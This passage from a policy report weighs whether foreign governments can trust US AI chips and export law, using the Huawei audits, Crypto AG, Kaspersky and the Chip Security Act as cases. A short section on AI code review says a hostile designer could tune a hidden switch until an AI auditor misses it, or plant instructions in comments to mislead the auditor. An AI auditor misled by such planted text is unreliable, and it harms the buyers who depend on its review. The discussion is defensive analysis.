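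*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests putting the guarantee processor in its own section of the chip, so the vendor could publish that section's design and keep the rest secret. Spreading the governance feature throughout the chip would make it harder for an owner to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit.

Public designs can also contain serious mistakes. MacDonald and colleagues note that a flaw in a root of trust can expose its keys or let an attacker forge attestations. If the flaw is in the circuits or the permanent start-up code, no update can remove it from chips already made. Closed designs have a mixed record too. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies. Lyngaas reported in October 2026 that attacks on the hardware behind major AI models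 could make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers (*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*).

These weaknesses affect both governments. The issuing state cannot rely on a location report if a smuggler can forge the chip's signature, and the buyer cannot rely on a statement that the firmware is clean if someone could have forged it. An intelligence agency might prefer an accidental flaw to a planted switch, because it could use the flaw and truthfully deny having put it there.

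### Whether AI review has changed the odds

AI has made it easier to find accidental flaws. MacDonald and colleagues built a system in which AI agents read a project's code, challenge one another's findings and try to reproduce each flaw in a test. They ran it on OpenTitan, Caliptra and a third open project, OpenPRoT, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs. Many people could already read this code, so ordinary review can miss many such bugs.

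The system also missed many bugs. The researchers tested it on 34 known bugs in Caliptra that developers had fixed after the AI models' training data ended. It found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Even the better result, half the bugs, is below the 70% detection rate used earlier to illustrate the value of a clean audit, and nobody had deliberately hidden these bugs.

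A planted switch could be harder to find, because its designer could run the same AI system beforehand and revise the switch until the system no longer flagged it. MacDonald and colleagues also assume that the code contains nothing meant to mislead the AI, such as instructions hidden in comments, but a hostile designer might well include some. *CITADEL* (2026) demonstrates that attackers can also use AI to create hidden circuits.

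Still, if the design is public, a buyer can keep checking it. Across five scans with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 16 of the 25 issues that the researchers could match by location appeared in only one scan, so repeating the review finds more issues. The buyer can also repeat it whenever a better model comes out. To stay hidden, a switch planted in 2026 would also have to escape detection by the models available in 2028. The issuing state may have access to the best models first, but it can't revise a circuit that is already in the buyer's data centre.

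AI may help more by making mathematical proofs about chips easier to produce. A proof can cover every possible input, including a secret trigger that no tester would guess. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes an AI-assisted project that took seven days to build a chain of verified steps from a mathematical theorem, through a compiler, to a chip design sent for manufacture. The design had about 23,000 lines of hardware code written by AI agents, so it was far smaller than an AI accelerator.

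A root of trust or a guarantee processor might be small enough to verify in the same way. Its developers would have to prove a precise statement, for example that the component can halt the chip only after receiving four valid signatures. Governments could then check the proof with their own software, without trusting the AI that wrote it. They would still have to open sample chips to confirm that the factory had built the proven design, and the proof would not cover a switch elsewhere on the chip.

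## Case histories of earlier audits, secret access and cut-offs

Britain left the fullest public record of a government trying to determine by inspection whether it could rely on equipment from a state it distrusted. It examined the products of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, for ten years, then decided to remove them from its 5G networks anyway.

### Huawei's inspection centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, agreed its budget and supplied the source code that the centre inspected. But its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of the centre's managers. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say on which products the inspectors examined.

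From 2014, the centre was supervised by an Oversight Board, which the head of the NCSC chaired with a Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering, and repeatedly found no major concerns. Few buyers of AI chips could expect this much access.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the arrangements had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security. The board's 2017 report reached the same conclusion, but the next four years of work went less well.

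| Year of work | Products examined | Progress in matching code to deployed software | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 of 4 trial products, not yet in use | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | No operator could use the matched version | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 builds matched | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 builds met the standard | No overall improvement in quality |

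The inspectors could read Huawei's code but struggled to confirm that British networks were running it. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the code. When Huawei delivered all of it again in 2017, every new package contained more than the one it replaced. Huawei also could not get the same file when it built the same product twice, so the inspectors had nothing reliable to compare. The board had described both problems a year earlier while still calling the risks sufficiently mitigated, which is a good reason to read an audit's detailed findings as well as its overall conclusion.

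The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* blamed Huawei's build process. Some of its tools gave different results each time, and the computers that compiled the code held leftovers from earlier builds. Huawei had made one product reproducible, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software they weren't using. The centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* called this a "bespoke project", and the NCSC doubted that it would last.

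The centre's work was harder because four British operators were running five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, and it had to analyse each one. Huawei said they all came from a global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so it could not rely on inspections done in other countries. A buyer of AI chips should therefore ask the vendor to give every customer the same firmware file. Buyers could then share the work of inspecting it, and the vendor could not add a disabling switch to one country's version without creating a visible difference.

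The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone, including default passwords and basic memory errors. In 2019 they found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei's repair introduced another major one. The NCSC attributed the flaws to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state was responsible. But even if the flaws were accidental, they would have been just as useful to a Chinese spy as deliberate ones.

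The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. It could delay giving Huawei the full details of flaws of national significance, and did so in 2019. Britain needed the time to protect its networks, but the delay also meant that part of an intelligence agency knew about flaws that Huawei could not yet fix, in equipment that other countries may have been using. An American chip vendor would have the same objection to a foreign government's inspectors.

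### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020, after years of critical reports, the British government still thought it could manage the risk. It kept Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and capped its share of the rest at 35%. Six months later it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had.

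In May 2020 the United States restricted the supply of Huawei-designed chips to Huawei if they were made with American technology. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says TSMC reportedly decided soon afterwards to stop supplying the company. The NCSC expected Huawei to have to redesign its equipment around other companies' processors or create a supply chain without American technology, which would normally take decades.

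The inspectors would then face unfamiliar products made with untested tools. The NCSC thought that gaining confidence in them would be extremely challenging and perhaps impossible. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) said it would be impossible. The sanctions may not fully explain the decision to remove Huawei, because the US had been lobbying the UK to exclude the company and 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over the issue in March.

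The sanctions also affected the centre directly, because it was legally part of Huawei's British subsidiary. The new rule appeared to forbid Huawei from sending it affected equipment, designs or software. To keep it running, Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company that November, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*.

An audit of American AI chips would be more exposed to American export law than the arrangement in Banbury was, because the United States would be the issuing state rather than a third party. It could let a buyer's inspectors see this year's Nvidia design and forbid Nvidia to show them next year's. A buyer should at least get a promise of continued access before it installs the first chips, although the issuing state could break that promise.

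Britain prepared for a cut-off. Huawei offered to set aside enough equipment and spares to cover five years of planned work by two operators, and the NCSC recommended that Britain develop its own ability to maintain Huawei equipment. Spares would also protect a buyer of AI chips for a while, but domestic maintenance would be harder because the vendor must sign firmware repairs.

Public scrutiny declined after the ban. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had withheld the report due after 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the government later closed the oversight committee while Huawei equipment was still in use.

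### Kaspersky's transparency centres

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company. Newspapers then reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find secret files on an NSA contractor's home computer. Kaspersky replied that its program had collected the files as suspected malware, as antivirus software normally does, and that the company had deleted them. It also offered inspection to any government that wanted it.

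Kaspersky launched its Global Transparency Initiative in October 2017 and opened the first of several transparency centres in Zurich a year later. Visitors could read the source code, examine updates and rebuild the software to compare it with the released version. The company also moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland and paid for outside audits.

None of this persuaded the US Commerce Department, which banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans in June 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024). Officials knew about the transparency centres, because the Bureau's *Final Determination* (2024) cites the company's page about them in a footnote. The stated concern, in the passage quoted in JD Supra's *Commerce Department Bans Kaspersky* (2024), is the ability to gather Americans'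 data for the Russian government.

Reading source code can't remove that ability. An antivirus program has access to almost everything on a computer, sends suspicious files to its maker and receives new instructions several times a day. An inspector who approves one version knows little about what the next update will do. Clean code also doesn't change Russia's legal power over the company. Kaspersky complained that it had offered verification by an independent third party, and that the department had acted on "theoretical concerns" instead of examining the products.

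The concerns were largely about what could happen, as are a buyer government's concerns about a kill switch. The United States, the buyer in this case, decided that inspection could not make up for a hostile state's power over the seller. A Chinese official could apply much the same reasoning to Nvidia, and American officials who consider it sound can hardly call that unreasonable.

The comparison is less exact for an isolated data centre. Antivirus software is of little use without frequent updates, whereas a chip can run for months on old firmware. The United States also found it easier to be strict because Americans had plenty of other antivirus programs. Buyers of advanced AI chips have far fewer alternatives.

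The ban also gave Kaspersky until 29 September 2024 to stop updating software that Americans already used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Bans Kaspersky Over Alleged Kremlin Links* (2024). International Trade Insights (2024) reports that Kaspersky had begun closing its American business in July. Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky used its update system to replace its program on many American computers with UltraAV, another company's antivirus. Some owners were surprised to find software they had not chosen. Kaspersky presumably meant to keep them protected, but the replacement showed that whoever controls an update channel can completely change a product after it is sold.

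### Crypto AG

Kaspersky's critics worried about what a government might do with a supplier. Two governments owned Crypto AG without its customers' knowledge.

Crypto AG was a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which governments used to protect diplomatic and military messages. More than 120 countries bought them, partly because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020 the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed that the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The journalists had obtained the agencies' internal histories of the operation.

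A cipher machine of this type mixes each message with a stream of characters that should look random to anyone without the key. The NSA helped to design versions whose streams contained hidden regularities, so that its computers could work out the rest of the stream. The United States then intercepted the encrypted messages in the usual way and read them. The machines did not send secret copies of messages to anyone, so customers who monitored them for unexpected transmissions would have found nothing.

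Customers tested what they bought, so the designers looked for weaknesses that standard statistical tests would miss and that would look like honest mistakes if found. When Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War in 1982, the company sent a mathematician who was working with the agencies. He blamed an older voice scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main machines were still unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company.

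Most of Crypto AG's employees knew nothing about its real owners, so they could reassure customers sincerely. Iran arrested the salesman Hans Bühler in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he had no secret to reveal. His case and a 1995 investigation by the *Baltimore Sun* made suspicions about the company public. Several countries suspended or cancelled their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying.

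The BND sold its share in 1993 because it feared exposure, while the CIA stayed until 2018. Both agencies stood to gain from listening, but they seem to have judged differently the two other factors that determine whether a promise is credible: how likely discovery was and how much it would harm them. The public did not get firm proof for fifty years, and by then the penalty fell mostly on a company that had already broken up.

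A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in November 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind Crypto AG. A buyer of AI chips that wants a neutral escrow agent or auditor therefore has to find out who owns and pays that organization and what the organization's home government would tolerate, even if it is based in Switzerland.

Sharing control between two states didn't protect customers either, because both states wanted to read the messages. The targets included NATO members such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. Allies may be right to expect that the United States won't shut down their data centres, but they would be unwise to expect it not to spy on them.

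Unlike many of Crypto AG's customers, modern buyers can encrypt their data with published methods that researchers worldwide have tried to break, and generate the keys on hardware from another supplier. That would protect data on its way in and out of an AI chip. But the chip has to decrypt the data to work on it, so the buyer would still be exposed to anything hidden in the chip.

### The prosecutor's email account

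A cut-off can be as simple as cancelling an email account. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported, citing staff at the court, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

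Microsoft denied that it had cut off the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that "at no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC". Both accounts can be true, because the official lost his account while the court kept its service. Microsoft's wording leaves open who disconnected him, and whether the court would have lost more if he had stayed connected.

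It may not matter much to a buyer government who closed Khan's email account. An administrator can close an account with the ordinary controls and needs no hidden function, so even a truthful "no kill switch" promise from Microsoft would not have protected him. American sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the people they name, and a company that ignores them risks heavy penalties.

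The effects went beyond email. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, in August 2025, and he told *Le Monde* that companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts. In October 2025, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. Microsoft has since made pledges to European governments about continuity of service.

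A chip in a ministry's own building is harder to cut off than an account on Microsoft's servers, because the owner can keep it running without the vendor's help. But a ministry is in much the same position as Khan if it rents AI chips from an American cloud company, or if its chips need a licence that an American company renews.

### The F-35 and the difference between a switch and an update

Fears of a kill switch in the F-35, an American fighter jet that many European countries fly, spread in March 2025 after the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper *Bild* that the switch was more than a rumour. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that one existed, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft.

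No public evidence has contradicted the denials, but they didn't address the larger problem of dependence on American support. The jet relies on American software for planning missions and managing maintenance, on files that help it to recognise enemy radars, and on a shared international supply of spare parts. Most foreign air forces can't produce all of these themselves. If the United States withheld them, the jets could still fly at first, but they would gradually become less effective and harder to repair. The Hensoldt spokesman himself pointed to the mission-planning system as the easier way to keep the jets on the ground.

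As with chips, a supplier can truthfully deny that a switch exists and still cut off supply, so the two risks call for different remedies. A buyer would want inspection to guard against a switch, but if updates were withheld it would need spare parts, the right to modify the software and people who knew how to do it. Israel negotiated unusual freedom to put its own systems on its F-35s, which suggests that a valued customer can obtain some of these protections. A buyer of AI chips might ask for the equivalent, such as driver source code and permission to maintain it.

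### Equipment that both sides have to trust

Arms-control researchers have worked on a version of the problem in which each side assumes the other might cheat. Suppose a state, the host, has promised to dismantle nuclear warheads, and foreign inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds weapons-grade plutonium. A detector can identify plutonium by its gamma rays, but detailed measurements could also reveal how the warhead works. The host fears that a detector supplied by the inspectors would record its secrets, while the inspectors fear that one supplied by the host would give a false reading.

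An information barrier addresses the host's fear by sealing the detector and its electronics inside a box that shows only a coloured light, for example green if the plutonium meets the agreed standard and red if it does not. The detailed measurements never leave the box. FlexHEG's guarantee processor works on the same principle.

The inspectors still have to trust the light, so both sides design the box together and keep it simple enough for each to understand every part. They then build several identical copies, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the rest home to dismantle. If the host has secretly rigged one of ten boxes to show green every time, it escapes detection only if the inspectors pick that box, a chance of one in ten. If it rigs all ten, they have nine opportunities to find the alteration.

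This works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged box when they open it. They also can never open the box they used, because the host won't let it leave the building once it has measured a warhead.

Britain and Norway began testing such methods together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians, who have no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and British specialists played inspectors from a country without them. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors followed it through dismantlement with seals, cameras and a prototype information barrier that engineers from both countries had developed. In a second exercise in 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British site while their hosts tried to give them enough access without exposing anything sensitive.

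The two governments concluded that a host could let foreign inspectors into sensitive places without giving away secrets, if both sides prepared carefully. They had more trouble confirming that an object was a real warhead when the process began, because seals and cameras can show only that it stayed the same afterwards. Similarly, location checks can follow only the chips that someone has registered.

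The exercises are encouraging about the engineering, but they were a weaker test of whether the approach works between parties that distrust each other, because Britain and Norway are close allies and neither had much reason to cheat. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency had worked on comparable equipment from 1996 to 2002. They built prototypes but never put them into routine use.

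AI chips are also far harder to design jointly than information barriers. An information barrier makes one slow measurement with modest electronics, so it is practical for two countries to build ten and take nine apart. An H100 is far more complicated, and its designer is reluctant to share the details. Joint design is more realistic for a small separate part, such as a guarantee processor, or for the gateway that checks messages leaving a data centre.

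In 2019, the arms-control researchers Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II computer. They reasoned that nobody making chips in the 1970s would have planted a switch to defeat a warhead inspection decades later. A 6502 is far too slow for AI, but it might be able to verify the occasional short message that a location check requires. Old chips would also be much easier to inspect under a microscope.

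### What a handful of cases can support

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often governments betray their customers, because they are well known only for having gone wrong or for somebody's fear that they would. The sample leaves out suppliers that quietly kept their promises, which makes betrayal look more common than it is, and betrayals that nobody discovered, which makes it look less common. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

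Crypto AG was one compromised supplier, but estimating how often suppliers are compromised requires knowing how many suppliers there were and how many others were compromised. A rate of one in ten would be alarming, while one in a thousand might be tolerable for most purposes. Only the intelligence agencies could supply the figures, and they have no reason to.

The choice of cases also affects how effective inspection appears. In 2023 Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, reported finding hidden code in trains made by the Polish company Newag. The code could stop a train from running after it had spent time at a competitor's repair workshop, which the code detected from the train's location. Newag denied responsibility. A reader might conclude from this case alone that a few skilled outsiders could find any kill switch, or from Crypto AG alone that nobody could.

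These cases can refute claims that something never happens. A seller can't argue that no democratic government would secretly weaken a product sold to its allies, because the United States and West Germany did. Nor can it argue that a company's good intentions will keep a service running when sanctions forbid it. But the cases don't prove that a buyer's own chips contain a kill switch. None of them involves an AI chip, and nobody has publicly shown that there was hidden sabotage in the Huawei and F-35 cases, the two where people suspected it most loudly.

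## Legal evidence: what statutes, contracts and treaties can promise

A legal commitment is easier to offer than any technical guarantee because nobody has to redesign or inspect a chip. Its weakness is that the issuing state usually writes it and can later change it. Successive drafts of the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would make exporters check for smuggled AI chips, show how much Congress was willing to promise foreign buyers.

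### How the Chip Security Act changed

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House bill, the *Chip Security Act*, in May 2025. Its original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a slower and more flexible version 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga proposed adding a further revision to the annual defence bill through the House *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

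The changes, some of which Rehman pointed out, mostly gave Commerce more time and more discretion.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Acceptable checks | Location verification | Location verification, audits, attestations or other methods | The same four options |
| Reporting suspected diversion to Commerce | Required | Required | At Commerce's discretion |
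| Deadline for studying further features | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Commerce must impose the features it finds appropriate | Yes | No | No |

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one is very likely to become law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal reported the next day that the final text would be released within days, so the wording that matters most to buyers could still change.

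### Whether "does not require" means "forbids"

The May 2025 bill had no clause ruling out kill switches. It required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, along with ways to verify workloads. It also let Commerce add features to serve any national security or foreign policy objective it considered appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law read the study as covering deliberate slowdowns and kill switches, which seems fair.

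The June amendment dropped all of this language and added a disclaimer. Nobody may read the section as directing the Secretary of Commerce to "require any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of an AI chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area.)

This clause establishes only that Congress has not ordered a kill switch. It does not forbid one, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, is wrong to claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms. To forbid a kill switch, Congress could have written that the Secretary may not require one.

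A judge might still rely on the clause to rule against Commerce if it tried to impose a kill switch under this section alone. But Commerce has other powers, and another item in the same list preserves "any other enforcement authority" that it or any other agency holds. Commerce already attaches conditions to export licences, so it could probably make a disabling feature a condition of selling to a particular country. The clause also doesn't stop a vendor from adding a kill switch voluntarily or withholding updates.

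The duty to study further features remains, but in vaguer terms. Within two years of the Act becoming law, and then annually for three years, Commerce must assess possible "enhancements". These cover any method Commerce considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which would include a disabling feature. Commerce then has up to two years to require the enhancements on exported chips. If the Act became law in December 2026, a buyer might not know until December 2030 which enhancements from the first assessment its next order would have to include.

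Commerce could also require different mechanisms in different regions, or for different parties, to suit American foreign policy. Inspectors in Brazil could then not rely on work done in other countries, a problem Britain had with Huawei.

### Who would receive the location data

Both the May 2025 bill and the June amendment let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip, including its location and current user. The bill required only companies with an export licence or similar authorisation to supply this information. The amendment extends the duty to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the March version, notes that companies without licences would also have to answer Commerce's requests. Congress softened the language on disabling chips but widened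 the power to collect data about them.

The June text does not limit use of the record to catching smugglers. The amendment applies the confidentiality rules in the main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but these mainly keep licensing information from the public, and they allow agencies that enforce export controls to share it. A buyer government should assume that American intelligence agencies could obtain a list of its AI data centres.

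The buyer may have some influence over how the checks work, because Commerce must explain how its rules would apply in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws, and offer flexibility where those laws require it. A country that passed such a law before the rules were final would have a stronger case for running the landmark servers itself or keeping detailed records within its borders.

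Some owners could avoid location checks if an American company, or another organisation that Commerce trusts, periodically attests that all the chips are accounted for. The chips then don't have to send anything. But an American company or its subsidiary must continuously control the chips' operation, repair and disposal, so the buyer would avoid a small disclosure but depend much more on a company subject to American orders.

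### What supporters and critics say about the Act

Supporters argue that checks would benefit buyers too. The May 2025 bill's preamble anticipated "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries, and the June amendment asks Commerce to recommend any export controls it could relax for chips with security mechanisms. But the recommendations would not be binding, and CBO expects Commerce to deny more export licences under the Act. CBO also assumes only ten extra staff, which suggests that Commerce would rely heavily on vendors to do the checks.

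The chip industry has resisted the bill. Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, was the main reason for the longer deadlines, but offers no direct evidence. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that tracking was technically feasible. If so, the industry's objection is more about cost, trust or sales than about engineering.

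The June amendment made some concessions to cybersecurity critics. Its disclaimer also covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, and location checks that require hardware changes. These additions share the weakness of the kill-switch clause, because Congress would decline to require such mechanisms but would not prohibit them. China objected to the whole approach, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its complaint in July about adding the chip measures to the defence bill.

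### Powers that remain whatever the Act provides

American export controls follow a chip after its sale. They also cover software and technical information, so the Commerce Department can require a licence for firmware and drivers as well as hardware, and can do so by letter to a single company. In May 2025, Commerce sent such letters to the makers of chip-design software, and Synopsys, one of the largest, halted sales and support in China without anyone having to disable anything remotely. Commerce withdrew the restrictions about five weeks later as relations improved.

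The president has wider powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can forbid Americans to deal with a foreign government, company or individual. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, whose email account became a symbol of European dependence, are based on this law. People who deliberately break such sanctions risk up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would keep serving a sanctioned customer.

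It is less clear whether the government can force a company to sabotage its own product. In 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write and sign a version of the iPhone's software that would let the FBI guess a dead attacker's passcode. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no higher court settled the question. An order to sign malicious firmware for a foreign ministry's chips would raise much the same issue, although courts tend to defer more to the president on foreign threats than on domestic crime.

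Buyers should therefore treat the government's power to withhold support as well established and its power to compel sabotage as uncertain. That uncertainty gives buyers some protection if the vendor is willing to contest an order, but none if the vendor cooperates quietly or an intelligence agency exploits a flaw without asking the vendor.

### Data requests and intelligence law

The CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a communications or cloud company subject to American jurisdiction must obey a valid warrant for data it controls, even if it keeps the data abroad. The company can challenge the warrant, but the Act's procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only the laws of countries that have signed a special agreement with the United States.

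This law has little effect on a ministry that runs its own chips, because Nvidia doesn't hold the data on a chip it has sold. It matters more to a ministry that rents chips from an American cloud company. American courts could also order a vendor to hand over telemetry it had collected, which is another reason to prefer designs that never send it.

Surveillance under intelligence law requires less justification than a criminal warrant does. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a court approves the government's general procedures, and officials then choose foreign targets abroad without asking a judge about each one. In 2024 Congress broadened the range of companies that must assist, adding many with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Some data centre operators could be among them. American agencies can also spy abroad under Executive Order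 12333, without any company's help.

Many of these demands come with an order to keep them secret. A vendor might truthfully announce in January that it had never received such a demand, get one in March, and be unable to correct its statement. Buyers could ask the vendor to repeat the statement regularly and treat its absence as a warning, but this works only if the law lets the vendor stop making it.

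In 2022 President Biden gave Europeans an unusual protection by creating a review court where people in approved countries can complain about American surveillance. Complainants never learn whether any surveillance took place, because the standard reply is that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy. The court also protects personal data rather than state secrets, and a later president could revoke the executive order it rests on.

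### Rules that change after purchase

In November 2026 the United States changed the terms on which foreign companies could use chips they already owned. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) announced a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips over the internet by customers in another country. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule's scope in its guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

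Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centres that share workloads.

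The rule also covers a change of use after the sale. If a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rented them all to a Chinese company, it might need an American licence even though the chips never moved. This is because export law can treat a new use or user within a country as a transfer.

Data centres already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", so the penalty is the loss of future supply. Morrison Foerster says BIS also made contestable claims about the legal status of earlier deployments. Some owners may therefore learn that the United States now disputes arrangements they believed were lawful when they made them.

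The rule took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for public comment afterwards. It also formally repealed most of a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, which the government had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. A buyer planning a three-year investment at the start of 2025 would have faced three different policies in less than two years.

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that usually writes such rules, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. A buyer that had spent years building a good relationship with Commerce might have had little warning of the rule.

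The rule shows that the issuing state can restrict how foreign owners use their chips without a governance feature, and without breaking any promise about kill switches. It is not evidence that the United States would disable an ally's chips. It targets Chinese access, and a Malaysian hospital using its own H100s can carry on as before.

### Microsoft's promises to Europe

Vendors can also make promises, and Microsoft's are among the most detailed. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft would use every legal means, including going to court, to contest any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. He said the company would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. Microsoft also said that it kept backup copies of its code in Switzerland, and that European partners would have the legal right to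 use the code if its legal challenge failed.

Microsoft's promise to sue is believable because the company can keep it without breaking American law. A lawsuit could also make a cut-off slower and more public. But Microsoft did not promise to disobey the order if it lost, and a court might let the order take effect while the case continued, which could leave a ministry without its computers for months.

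The Swiss copy would help only if someone other than Microsoft could use it. Running a large cloud service takes trained staff and working data centres as well as code. Sanctions could also make it illegal for Microsoft to hand over the code once the dispute had begun. European partners would be safer if an agent that Microsoft did not control gave them the code and the right to use it before the dispute began.

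For AI chips, a deposit of source code would have to include a signing key, or the chip would have to accept one of the buyer's own keys. Otherwise, the chip would reject repaired firmware because it lacked a valid signature.

Microsoft was more cautious about data. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without French approval. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft resisted unfounded requests.

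His answer is more informative than most corporate assurances because it went against his employer's commercial interest. It also fits the law, since a company can promise to challenge a warrant but not to ignore a valid one. His statement that it had never happened is weaker evidence, because a French executive might not know about a secret order served on the parent company.

### What a foreign buyer could enforce, and where

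A buyer with a written promise still needs a court that can enforce it. Most legal systems excuse a company from performing a contract if a new law makes performance illegal, and vendors often write such an exception into their terms. The buyer would then have no claim for damages in the situation it feared. It should try to negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to refund part of the price if a government order stops support, though sanctions might block the refund.

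A buyer can sue more easily in its own courts if the vendor has a local subsidiary with money or property. A judge in Brasília could fine Nvidia's Brazilian business, but could not make engineers in California sign a firmware update. A 1996 European Union law forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. Many large European companies still left Iran after the United States restored sanctions in 2018, because they had more to lose in the American market.

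Suing the American government is harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows lawsuits over some wrongs by federal employees, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The June version of the Chip Security Act would also put Commerce's decisions under a provision that exempts export controls from the ordinary law on judicial review. Constitutional arguments might still be available, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

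The vendor would have a better chance in an American court than its customer would, so Microsoft's promise to litigate is more valuable than it first appears. A buyer of AI chips could reasonably ask Nvidia for the same promise, though the protection would still depend on how hard the company chose to fight its own government.

### Treaties and arbitration

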